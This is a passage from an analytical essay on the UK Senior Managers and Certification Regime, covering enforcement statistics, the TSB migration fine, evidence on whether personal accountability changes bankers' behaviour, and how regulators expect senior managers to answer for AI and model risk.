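The best public evidence on q comes from the FCA's answers to freedom of information requests. According to *Reference Case Number* FOI11771, the FCA opened 12 investigations into senior managers under the SMCR in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in 2024, though the last figure runs only to October (HSF Kramer, 2024). Over the same period, the FCA closed 32 such investigations. It dropped the SMCR allegations during two of them. Of the other 30, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 ended with no formal action.

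Outcomes were similar in the early years. The FCA's *Reference Case Number* FOI9138 covers 2016 to 2020, when 18 investigations into senior managers produced one fine or censure, one ban, one written undertaking and 15 decisions to take no further formal action. Across the two periods, which exclude 2021, four of the 48 people were fined, censured or banned.

These are outcomes of investigations, whereas q is the chance of a penalty after a failure. To estimate q, we also need the chance that a failure leads to an investigation, which the FCA's figures do not give. But they do suggest a ceiling for q. If two in 30 investigations end in a penalty, q would be only about 0.07 even if the FCA investigated a senior manager after every failure, and the incentive in the example would be £12,500. For q to be 0.02, the FCA would have to investigate a senior manager after three failures in ten, which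 already seems high. On this evidence, the £5,500 incentive is much more realistic than the £32,500 one.

The record may understate the present risk. The FCA has been clearing a backlog, so many of the cases it closed may have been weak or old. Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025) reports that the FCA's open cases of all kinds fell from 591 in 2023 to 376 in July 2025. The FCA also opened seven investigations into senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them into chief executives, though Ashurst suspects that these people work at smaller firms. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026) shows that 56% of all the cases the FCA closed in 2025/26 ended in enforcement action, up from 42% the year before. Those figures include companies as well as individuals, so the rate for senior managers could be quite different.

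Investigations are also slow. Those the FCA closed between November 2024 and July 2025 took 62 months on average, according to Ashurst. An executive deciding whether to delay a launch will probably give less weight to a penalty five years away than to this year's bonus. But five years under investigation is unpleasant and may damage a career even if no action follows. The formula leaves out this burden, which 28 of the 30 senior managers in the FCA's recent figures bore without receiving a penalty.

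FOI11771 also lists the main issue in each of the 23 investigations into senior managers that were open at the time. Seven concerned honesty, integrity or reputation, three concerned "senior manager failings" and three concerned systems and controls. There is no category for models, and a case about a model could be counted under either of the last two. The FCA's figures therefore don't show whether any senior manager has been penalised for model risk. They also leave out cases brought by the PRA, which wrote the principles on model risk. None of the best-known penalties on senior bankers was for model risk, though one was for something close to it.

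### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its computer systems off a platform run by its former owner, Lloyds. SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell, had developed the new platform. The customer data moved across safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

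Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer and held SMF18, the senior manager function for responsibilities that the other functions do not cover. He was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for TSB's relationship with SABIS. About two weeks before the migration, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied on confirmations from other suppliers that came with caveats. According to the PRA's final notice, these assurances were partly statements of "good intention or expectations" rather than reports of work already done.

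Abarca vouched for the letter in a single paragraph of the memo that recommended going ahead. He had not checked whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it, and the board's papers did not include the letter. He also had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after several smaller launches had problems. The PRA concluded in April 2023 that he had breached a conduct rule for senior managers by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier properly. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

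The PRA calculated Abarca's fine as 15% of his annual income of £777,357, or £116,600, then reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It considered increasing the fine for deterrence but decided this was unnecessary. According to the Bank of England, TSB had paid the two regulators £48.65 million four months earlier, so Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's.

A fine of this size does not fit Polinsky and Shavell's account very well. In their model, public penalties work because they exceed anything the employer can impose, but TSB could have taken about a tenth of a year's income from Abarca by cutting his bonus. If L in the formula is only the £81,620 fine, the personal penalty adds just £4,100 or so to the incentive, even if it is certain to follow a failure, so most of the deterrent effect must come from the damage to a career.

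The case matters more for what it shows about reasonable steps. Many banks buy models from suppliers that will not fully explain them. An executive who relies on the supplier's own assurance when telling the board that such a model is sound is in much the same position as Abarca, who relied on a letter from SABIS.

### Jes Staley and the Wells Fargo executives

Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, received heavier penalties for conduct that had little to do with managing risk. The FCA and the PRA fined him £642,430 in 2018 over how he responded to a whistleblower's letter. In 2019 he approved a letter from Barclays to the FCA that misdescribed his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. The FCA decided to ban him from senior roles and fine him £1.8 million, and he took the case to the Upper Tribunal. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025)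 explains that the Tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had since decided to withhold deferred shares he might otherwise have received.

The rules Staley broke, as listed in the FCA's final notice, concern integrity and openness with regulators, as does the duty Achilles Macris breached in the London Whale case. It is easier to prove from hundreds of emails that someone misled a regulator than to prove that someone supervised a model badly. Executives may well have learned to be careful about what they tell the FCA, which is useful but does not make models more accurate.

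In the United States, the OCC pursued several former executives of Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. In January 2020 the former chief executive, John Stumpf, agreed to pay $17.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from banking. By then the bank's board had already cancelled or taken back about $69 million of his pay, roughly four times the OCC's penalty.

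Banks can sometimes punish their leaders severely. Polinsky and Shavell had in mind people like the captain of a supertanker, whose assets are tiny beside the damage from an oil spill, but senior bankers often have millions in deferred pay that the bank can withhold. A bank can't stop a competitor from hiring someone it has dismissed, so a ban is the most distinctive penalty a regulator can add. Wells Fargo and Barclays did punish their leaders, but they acted after a public scandal. A bank that quietly corrects a £400 million capital shortfall is under much less pressure to penalise the executives involved, and a regulator may be the only one with a reason to ask it to.

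### Could the low numbers mean that deterrence works?

Bovill, a regulatory consultancy, rejected one possible explanation, that regulators penalise few senior managers because few deserve it. In MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*, it pointed to how many cases were closed without action. Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* argues more cautiously that the statistics do not necessarily mean the regime has failed.

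Bovill's inference is weaker than it looks. Polinsky and Shavell recommend penalising employees only if they fall below a standard of care, which is roughly what the UK's reasonable-steps test does. If the threat works perfectly, everyone meets the standard and nobody is penalised. Accidents still happen, but the regulator finds that the managers behaved reasonably and closes the cases. We would therefore expect a high rate of closures from a very successful regime, but also from one in which managers are careless and regulators cannot prove it. The FCA says its "no further action" category from 2016 to 2020 includes cases with too little evidence and some that it dealt with in other ways, such as through supervision. Penalty counts can't distinguish between these explanations, so evidence of how bankers behave is more useful.

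### Insurance and indemnities

A personal penalty deters much less if somebody else pays it. The FCA's rules prohibit a firm from paying an FCA fine imposed on a current or former employee, and from taking out insurance against one. This prohibition doesn't cover the executive's legal fees, so someone else could pay those. An executive banned from working in the industry has to serve the ban personally, although insurance or an employer could offset some of the lost income.

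Banks can still pay executives more for taking jobs that carry this risk, but the higher pay need not remove the deterrent. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the employer raises wages for this reason, and the employee takes care anyway, because an accident would still bring a fine. They would also allow insurance in some circumstances, since people who dislike risk may otherwise be too cautious. They require the combined penalties on the employee and the employer to equal the harm. That rule is hard to apply to a weak model that has left a bank short of capital but has not yet cost anyone money.

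### Blaming the wrong person

Large organisations make decisions through many people, and regulators who need a culprit may choose whoever has the clearest job description. TSB's migration went through executive and board committees, and the bank's risk and audit staff gave opinions on it. Abarca, the chief information officer, shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager. It is reasonable to ask why so much of the personal blame should fall on him.

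In this case there is a decent answer to the charge of scapegoating. He was responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and the other directors could not challenge a letter that was missing from their papers. The PRA fined him for how he handled his own responsibilities, not for the whole failure. The invented mortgage case is harder. The chief risk officer never saw the validator's warning, and the people who closed it may be too junior for the duty of responsibility to apply to them. If the PRA fined the officer only because it could not fine anyone else, that would be scapegoating.

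Mistakes like this are unfair to the person punished, and they also affect others. Polinsky and Shavell warn that if courts sometimes punish people who were careful, others will take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities. A chief risk officer who expects to be blamed for any error might keep an old, inaccurate model because it is familiar, and refuse a better one that would be harder to defend. But not penalizing individuals can also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell point out that members of a team may take less care because nobody can establish who was at fault. Written responsibilities help establish fault, and they make it easier for an innocent executive to show that a task belonged to someone else.

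### Rewarding paperwork

The objection I expect bankers to recognise most readily is that the reasonable-steps test rewards evidence of care more than care itself. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that a number of firms are revisiting their "Reasonable Steps frameworks", the procedures that help senior managers show they have met the test. Only some of this work will improve how banks are run, and the rest will just add paperwork.

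The earlier numbers show how serious this could be. Suppose the weak model has a 10% chance of failing, which a proper repair would cut to 5%. After a failure, an executive who did nothing has a one in five chance of a personal penalty, and one who can show they took reasonable steps has none. The expected loss for an executive who does nothing is then 0.1 × (£50,000 + £600,000), or £65,000. For one who has the model properly repaired and properly records the work, it is 0.05 × £50,000, or £2,500.

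But suppose the executive leaves the model alone and assembles a convincing file of minutes and sign-offs. If the regulator accepts the file, the expected loss is 0.1 × £50,000, or £5,000. The paperwork has saved the executive £60,000, and repairing the model would save only £2,500 more. That £2,500 is the same incentive to repair the model that the executive would have had with no personal liability. If regulators can't tell a real repair from a good file, a higher q leads to more paperwork without improving the models.

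How far this happens depends on what regulators look at. Abarca had a letter from the supplier and a signed attestation, and the PRA fined him because nobody had tested the claims in them. A supervisor examining the mortgage model could similarly pick a few of the validators' closed objections and ask to see what changed in the model afterwards.

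## Did personal accountability change how banks behave?

Bankers in Britain and Australia mostly say personal accountability has made them more careful. Most of the evidence consists of such statements, and few researchers have compared accountable bankers with similar ones who had less at stake. The best comparison comes from New England in the 1870s, when bank managers could lose their own property, and it suggests that personal liability reduces risk-taking. None of this research measured whether banks' models got better.

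### What firms told the PRA

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) covers roughly the regime's first four years. It draws on interviews, the PRA's own records and a survey of PRA supervisors, about 70% of whom said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. The best-known figures come from a voluntary survey that the PRA sent to 140 banks and insurers in early 2020, which received 120 responses. At each firm, the senior manager in charge of implementing the regime answered one set of questions, and the unit that did the work answered another. Some 94% of the managers and 96% of the units said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry.

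The senior managers surveyed by the PRA were less positive about changes in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues: 83% reported an improvement and 14% saw no change. Handovers between senior staff improved at 94% of firms. This could matter for models, because a new chief risk officer may inherit dozens of unresolved validation findings. But handovers are also among the easier things to improve on paper without improving them in practice.

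The PRA acknowledged that a regulator should be cautious about a survey of firms it regulates. A bank that says the regime has changed nothing may have to explain whether it implemented the regime properly. The people the PRA questioned were also responsible for making the regime work, so calling it useless would have meant criticising their own efforts.

Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample of 120 firms was less than 10% of the 1,500 the PRA regulates. This is a weaker criticism, since a sample that size can be quite representative if the PRA chooses the firms sensibly and they answer honestly. Honest answers are harder to ensure than a sensible choice of firms. Reid's own interviewees all asked for anonymity because they considered it sensitive to discuss how their firms complied.

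Ordinary staff have less reason to overstate the regime's benefits. The PRA cites a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, which asked employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. In 2019, 66% agreed, up from 58% in 2016. This improvement is more believable than the one the PRA's own survey might suggest, but much smaller. The regime began in 2016, so these figures do not show whether the share was already rising before then. The survey also covered more employees over time, which could have raised the average even if no bank had changed.

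Besides opinions, the PRA had records on discipline and pay cuts, but neither set shows a clear effect. Firms must notify the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, it received 16 notifications about senior managers, across roughly 7,850 senior management roles. The PRA called the total number of notifications modest. Firms also reported cutting variable pay after nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018. However, the rules requiring such cuts are older than the SMCR, and the PRA could not establish that the SMCR had led to more or larger cuts.

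### Industry surveys and the Treasury's call for evidence

About three years after the regime began, UK Finance, the banks' trade association, published a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 banks. According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, UK Finance concluded that banks had become more cautious and that senior managers' attitudes to risk had changed, but it found less evidence of change among other staff. The finding about other staff is probably more reliable, because a trade association has an interest in showing that its members have reformed.

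In a poll of nearly 200 professionals by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data company, 71% thought the regime had had a positive effect on the industry (Compliance Monitor's *Investment bankers show support for Senior Managers Regime*). That is well below the PRA's 94% and 96%. The gap is consistent with firms flattering their regulator, but it is only suggestive because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

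In 2023 the Treasury asked for evidence on the regime, and 75 organisations responded. Only three were consumer or campaign groups: the Financial Services Consumer Panel, Spotlight on Corruption and the Transparency Task Force. Most of the others were financial firms, trade associations and their advisers. In its summary, the Treasury reported a broad consensus that the regime had improved governance but cost too much to comply with. Several respondents said the regime had helped the Treasury manage market instability when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which would be very hard to test.

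These respondents knew that the government was considering a lighter regime, which most of them wanted. So their praise is a little more convincing than praise in a PRA survey, and their complaints about cost are a little less convincing. Several said that regulators had brought too few cases to deter anyone. The Treasury does not identify which respondents said this, though it would be striking if they were banks.

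In April 2026 HM Treasury cited the same call for evidence when it concluded that several of the regime's statutory requirements do not further improve governance or conduct. If firms' opinions are weak evidence that the regime works, they are also weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true of the annual certificates.

### Interviews with insiders

Interviews give a better idea of how the regime might change behaviour. *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) draws on interviews with senior people in the industry eight years after the regime began. Several said managers now made decisions more conscientiously, and some had noticed more professionalism and clearer records of how decisions were made. Others described managers who call in lawyers or avoid risks to protect themselves. These accounts can both be true, since a manager who fears blame may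 take more care over a decision and also get legal advice as protection.

The interviewees disagreed about whether the small number of penalties meant the regime had failed. In the journal version of the research, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), Hickman and Brener conclude that the lack of enforcement seems to matter little, except as a signal. Interviewees also described the PRA as more consistently engaged than the FCA, which they criticised for high staff turnover and a lack of expertise. If that is right, frequent questions from a supervisor may influence executives more than a remote chance of a fine. That would help banks manage model risk, which is mainly the PRA's concern.

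### Australia's accountability regime

Australia introduced its Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) for large banks in July 2018 and for the rest a year later. Each bank had to assign responsibilities to senior executives and directors, known as "accountable persons". *Banking Executive Accountability Regime*, published by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the banks, describes APRA's review of how three of the largest had implemented the regime. In December 2020 APRA concluded that BEAR had made individual accountability clearer, but APRA was reviewing its own regime and so had much the same difficulty as the PRA. Australia has since replaced BEAR, the subject of the research below, with the Financial Accountability Regime, which also covers insurers and pension funds.

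The fullest study, *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023), draws on a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations. It examines "felt accountability", a person's expectation that someone important will judge their decisions and reward or punish them accordingly. Sheedy's *Risk Governance* cites laboratory research in which people who expect to be judged look for more information and think harder about possible objections. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh conclude that BEAR made senior executives feel more accountable, and that this made them more diligent and proactive in managing risk.

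*Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) gives examples of changes in banks' behaviour. Committees were less prone to groupthink because members knew that individuals would have to answer for decisions. Senior managers consulted risk and compliance staff more often. Banks also approved spending on risk management that they might previously have refused.

These findings call for caution because the study relies on what people said about behaviour, not on loan losses or the number of control failures. Sheedy describes the interviewees as executives in risk, compliance and assurance, 18 of whom were accountable persons themselves. They were well placed to see whether colleagues listened to them, but they also had reason to like a regime that gave their departments more influence.

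In early results, Sheedy reported that registered accountable persons felt the most accountable, and that people who felt more accountable did not report excessive work stress. But accountable persons are also among the most senior people in a bank, and would probably have felt more accountable than their subordinates even without a new law.

BEAR's effect is also hard to isolate because the law came into force while a royal commission was investigating misconduct in Australian finance. In late 2019 a money-laundering scandal at Westpac, a large bank, led to the departure of its chief executive and chairman, and other banks hurried to review their own controls. Canestrari-Soh thinks BEAR amplified this reaction because executives could see themselves in the same position. That is plausible, but every bank was subject to both the scandals and the law, so the study cannot separate their effects.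 Banks that implemented BEAR more enthusiastically reported larger benefits, but this could be because the effort helped or because those banks were already better managed. Canestrari-Soh also warned that the effect could fade as memories of the scandals did.

A later APRA survey found that executives and staff without management roles saw their banks' risk culture differently, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Bank risk culture misalignment between perceptions and actual risk management capability*. This is a further reason not to rely on executives' own accounts.

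### Why British banks are hard to compare

Researchers could better estimate the effect of an accountability regime by comparing banks subject to it with banks that were not, before and after it began. If risk-taking fell by 10% at the first group and by 4% at the second, they would attribute only the extra six percentage points to the regime. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the regime.

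None of the British research described above includes such a comparison, and a suitable one would be hard to find. The SMCR applied to all UK banks from March 2016, so any unaffected banks would have to be abroad. Three months later the UK voted to leave the European Union, which gave British banks a separate reason to become more cautious. Comparing British and EU banks before and after the PRA's model risk guidance, SS1/23, would also be difficult. The UK abolished its cap on bankers' bonuses in October 2023, between the guidance's publication and its start date, while the EU kept its cap. If British banks then took more risk than French ones, it would be hard to say how much the guidance had restrained them.

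### New England bankers and their wedding dates

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) makes a cleaner comparison, between bank managers in New England from 1867 to 1880. Under the older common law, most of what a woman owned, apart from land, became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it if he could not pay his debts. New marital property laws protected the wife's property, but they limited liability only for managers who married afterwards. Two managers in the same state could therefore stand to lose quite different amounts because one had married a few years later than the other.

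This is a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control divide people into groups much as a random draw would. Few managers are likely to have timed their weddings around their bank's borrowing, so Koudijs and colleagues could compare banks whose managers married before the laws with banks whose managers married after them, and attribute at least part of the difference to liability.

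An invented example shows why the law might matter. Suppose a bank manager has $10,000 and his wife brought another $10,000 to the marriage. He is considering a loan that has an even chance of earning him $15,000 or ruining the bank, in which case creditors take everything they can reach. If he married before the law, he could lose all $20,000, so the loan would cost him $2,500 on average. If he married after it, he could lose only his own $10,000, so the loan would earn him $2,500 on average. He would then have a financial reason to make the loan, even though it is just as dangerous for depositors.

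Koudijs and colleagues found the pattern this reasoning predicts. Banks whose managers had married after a law passed had more debt relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to recognise losses. In the working-paper version, Koudijs and colleagues say these banks were more likely to "evergreen" loans by extending new credit to borrowers who would otherwise default. During the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878, these banks lost more capital and deposits than other banks.

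The effect was strongest for bankers whose wives came from relatively wealthy families, who had the most property to protect. Age alone would not explain this pattern, although managers who married later were probably younger and younger men may take more risks. The study also measures what banks did and how much they lost, so it does not depend on anyone's account of their own behaviour.

How far the result applies to the SMCR is less certain. A New England manager who was liable for a debt had to pay it, however carefully he had behaved. A UK senior manager is accountable for a task, and having taken reasonable steps is a defence. The New England manager could also lose much of his household's wealth, whereas the PRA fined Carlos Abarca of TSB about a tenth of a year's income.

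The managers also had different degrees of control. The head of a small nineteenth-century bank probably knew most of the large borrowers and could refuse them, whereas a chief risk officer today answers for a framework that other people use to build and check models. The New England study therefore supports the general idea that bankers take fewer risks when they have more to lose, but it is weak evidence of how much a British executive would respond to a smaller and less certain penalty.

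### The costs bankers report

Half of the firms in the PRA's survey said the SMCR had made the industry more risk-averse. Parliament created the regime after a financial crisis, so some of this was presumably intended. The survey does not distinguish between banks that turned down reckless loans and those that turned down good ones. Some firms said the caution came partly from not knowing what documentation the regulators expected, and that kind of caution is harder to defend as a benefit.

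In the New England research, greater liability does not seem to have deprived local industry of money. In a research brief, Koudijs and colleagues examined about 1,000 firms from the 1870 census of manufactures to see whether they used steam power, which was new and required a large investment. Firms were more likely to use it in counties with more bank capital, but it made no difference whether the local bank presidents had married before or after the laws. The finding does not show whether greater liability would discourage a modern bank from replacing an old model with a better one.

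Record-keeping is the most consistent complaint. In Australia, bankers mentioned the work of documenting the reasonable steps they had taken more often than any other drawback. In Britain, several respondents to the Treasury said unclear guidance led firms to do more than the rules required. None of these sources separates records that improve a decision from those that only protect the person who made it.

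The evidence on recruitment is more mixed. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the SMCR had not made any senior role hard to fill. A few had trouble finding a chief risk officer, the executive most likely to answer for models, because the job's responsibilities were so broad. Hickman and Brener heard that the SMCR had put off some candidates, especially for non-executive posts, but their interviewees did not support reports that executives demanded "danger money". According to A&O Shearman's *UK conduct regulator concludes no changes needed*, some firms told the FCA they worried that regulators might treat non-executives more like executives. The FCA replied that this was not the regime's purpose.

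Delays in approving candidates caused more trouble than candidates' unwillingness to take the jobs. A third of those who responded to the Treasury in 2023 said the delays had made the UK less competitive, though the regulators have since cleared the backlog.

The requirement for references may also discourage employers from recording criticisms. Firms told the PRA that they were nervous about hiring anyone whose reference contained one, and Hickman and Brener's interviewees said former employers sometimes wrote vague references because they feared being sued. If a criticism can end a career, an employer may leave it out, and the next bank then won't know about it.

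Some people also worried that banks would play safe by appointing executives who resembled their predecessors. The PRA had too little data to say whether this had happened.

### What this says about models

The PRA published its evaluation more than two years before SS1/23, so it could not ask about the executive responsible for models. It did ask about similar cases where it had told banks to make a senior manager responsible for new risks, such as climate change and the replacement of LIBOR. Most firms said this had clarified who was responsible. The PRA nevertheless advised its supervisors to limit the growth of such expectations and to use existing ones where possible, but it then added one for model risk in 2023.

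The Australian finding that senior managers consulted risk staff more often may be the most relevant to models, because a validator's objection has little effect if nobody with authority listens to it. But in the invented mortgage case, the model owner's team dismissed the warning before any executive saw it, and UK Finance found less evidence of change below the senior managers. A more attentive executive may still not learn about objections that junior staff have closed. Personal accountability would have prevented the failure in the mortgage case only if it had led the chief risk officer to check how the business dealt with objections in general.

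Numerical measures would help show whether banks changed their behavior, but most of the obvious ones are ambiguous. A bank's model inventory may grow because staff have listed spreadsheets that were already in use. The backlog of unresolved validation findings may grow because the bank has hired better validators. A larger budget may pay for testing or for record-keeping. Even a rise in the number of known errors can be a good sign, because it may mean the bank is looking harder for them.

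None of the studies described here tracks these measures before and after SS1/23 or isolates the effect of making an executive responsible for models.

### A study that could settle it

SS1/23 applies only to banks with permission to use internal models for capital. A researcher could compare the smallest of these banks with the largest that lack permission, before and after the guidance took effect. A useful measure would be the time a bank takes to fix a serious fault after a validator finds it. If the typical time fell from 300 days to 200 at banks inside the scope, and from 320 to 280 at those outside, the estimated effect of the guidance would be the 100-day improvement minus the 40-day one, or 60 days.

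The comparison would be imperfect because banks choose whether to apply for permission. Those that do may already have better models and more validators, and applying forces them to fix faults. The researcher could reduce this problem by using banks still waiting for a decision as the comparison group, although there may be few of them.

Banks outside the scope of the principles are also affected, since they are subject to the SMCR and may follow the principles voluntarily. Research on American banks has a similar difficulty. To study a 2018 law that relaxed banking rules, Chronopoulos and colleagues compared banks that had $50 billion to $250 billion in assets with banks that had $10 billion to $50 billion. *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data* (2026) points out that the smaller banks also received some relief, including from company-run stress tests. The comparison therefore measures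 the difference between two kinds of treatment, not the effect of reform against no reform. The paper also examines how much the estimate depends on the statistical model and the choice of comparison banks. A British researcher should publish both choices before seeing the results.

A more serious limitation is that SS1/23 introduced several changes at once. Even a perfect comparison of banks inside and outside its scope would measure their combined effect, not just the effect of making an executive responsible.

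The PRA could solve this if it ever extended the principles to the banks it left out. It could introduce the other standards at all of them on the same date, and draw lots to decide which must put an executive in charge immediately and which may wait two years. The delay would do the second group little harm, and chance alone would determine which banks had a responsible executive during that time.

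The small number of banks would still be a problem. Suppose there were 20 in each group, and the change in repair times typically varied by about 100 days from bank to bank. The difference between the groups would then have a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of about 32 days. An effect of 60 days would be slightly less than twice that, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The PRA could improve its odds of detecting such an effect by collecting several years of data before the change and choosing a measure that varies less between banks.

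Banks could also easily shorten repair times by closing objections without fixing anything. The PRA should therefore have independent reviewers take a random sample of closed objections and retest the models, without knowing which banks had a responsible executive. If banks with a responsible executive closed objections faster, but reviewers found as many remaining faults in their models as in other banks' models, the executive would have sped up the closing of objections without improving the repairs.

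## Can an executive answer for an AI model that is hard to explain?

The UK's reasonable-steps test assumes that a senior manager could have found out what a system was doing. This is usually true of older credit models. A validator can read the formula, see that each missed payment takes 30 points off an applicant's score, and explain this to an executive in a minute.

An AI model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that even its developers can't explain. The bank may have bought it from a supplier that keeps the details secret and changes the model often. An agentic AI system may answer a complaint and pay a refund without a person approving each step.

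A bank can face any one of these difficulties without the others, and only the first is about explanation. Suppliers were selling banks models with secret workings before AI was common. So when an executive says that nobody could have understood the model, the problem may have been a contract that the bank chose to sign rather than the mathematics.

### Whether to create an AI senior manager

UK regulators first raised the question formally in October 2022, in the Bank of England's *DP5/22*, a discussion paper on AI and machine learning. They asked whether to create a new senior management function for AI, which would be a new job, or to add AI to the responsibilities that every bank must assign to a senior manager. The second option would make an executive the bank already had responsible for AI.

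The answers came out in a feedback statement in 2023. According to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, the industry objected that its existing governance and the SMCR could already deal with AI, and the regulators agreed. FD Capital, which recruits finance directors, points out that responsibility for AI therefore falls on whoever already runs the area that uses it.

I think the industry was mostly right about this. A bank might use AI to detect fraud, price loans and screen job applicants, and a single executive for AI would have to answer for lending decisions controlled by the head of lending. But without such an executive, it is harder to know whom to ask. When the regulators told MPs that they still saw no need for a new function, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expected attention to focus on the chief operations function (SMF24), because its holder normally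 runs the bank's technology. At a bank within the scope of the PRA's model risk principles, another executive answers for the model risk management framework, and the head of lending answers for the loans. If an AI lending model is faulty, three senior managers could therefore each have a plausible reason to blame the other two.

At the start of 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. That January, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that lawyers also wanted the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers "on the hook" for AI failings.

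Firms were less united. The industry group TheCityUK said its members needed clarity about how the SMCR applies when a technology supplier is outside the regulators' reach. Some wanted non-binding worked scenarios. Others wanted clarification only where there was a demonstrated problem, perhaps because investigators might later cite guidance that was meant only as an illustration.

The FCA had meanwhile started the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance, which it published in July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the review made seven recommendations but left unchanged the senior managers regime and the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers. According to HSF Kramer, the review called the UK's rules a "credible foundation" but expected mismatches as AI becomes more autonomous.

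The review's main concern was risk to the whole financial system. If 20 banks rely on one supplier's model and it fails, the executive responsible at each bank may have taken reasonable steps, because none of them could see how many other banks had made the same choice. Personal accountability does little to reduce this risk. Someone who can see across banks, probably the regulator, has to watch for it.

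### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published the guidance it had promised, *AI in financial services* (2026). It consists of examples drawn from supervision, contact with the industry and the FCA's testing programmes. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

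Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reported that the FCA found governance lagging behind the use of AI, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reported that the regulator also saw a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers. Lawyers quickly predicted enforcement. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported failings at more than 200 firms.

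For a senior manager, these findings and the lawyers' advice come down to a few practical demands:

- know where the business uses AI, and compare each use with the FCA's examples, as Latham & Watkins recommends
- settle who is accountable for each use
- understand the risks well enough to put controls on them, which HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) treats as part of the existing duty
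- check suppliers properly and keep overseeing what their systems do, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025) had already advised before the FCA published its examples
- keep evidence of all this, and review it regularly

Nothing on this list is specific to AI, and a cautious manager could have written most of it in 2016. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects (Rundle 2026, in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). Examples are of limited help, because if the FCA praises a bank for checking a model every month, a manager whose bank checks every quarter still doesn't know whether that is unreasonable or just less good.

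The FCA could answer that any fixed number would be wrong for most models, and that a checklist would encourage the kind of paperwork that already worries bankers. That seems fair for monitoring, where the right interval depends on how fast a model changes, but less convincing for how much a manager has to understand. Firms have argued that answering for AI they do not fully understand is "unduly burdensome", and HCR Law reports that the FCA replied that understanding is reasonable to expect. The two sides may not mean the same thing by "understand". Nobody can fully trace how a large neural network reached a decision, but an executive can learn what it is for, what data it uses, when it tends to fail and how to turn it off. If the FCA expects only this practical knowledge, it could easily confirm that.

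In an update on agentic AI on 24 November, the FCA again placed the obligations on the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is also addressed to technology providers and social media platforms, many of which have no senior managers under the regime. US bank regulators, by contrast, left generative and agentic AI out of their model guidance. International standards are at an earlier stage. In June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, was consulting on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

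### What the PRA found

The PRA has been more specific than the FCA about models. It met the chief risk officers of 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). Its slides, the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe several weaknesses it had seen in banks. The responsible executive could have caught some of them without knowing anything about neural networks.

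The plainest failing concerned the tiers that determine how much checking each model gets. A bank's policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity, while its inventory lists AI models as low complexity. An executive can find this mismatch by sorting a spreadsheet. It would also be hard to defend afterwards, because the bank set the standard itself and had the evidence in its own files.

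Using the same technique in many models creates a subtler problem. Suppose a bank runs ten similar AI models, each on £500 million of loans, and rates each one as immaterial. Each rating may be correct, but a flaw in the shared technique would affect models covering £5 billion of loans. Only someone who sees the whole inventory can identify the total exposure, and under the PRA's principles that person is the executive responsible for the framework.

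#### Explanations that mislead

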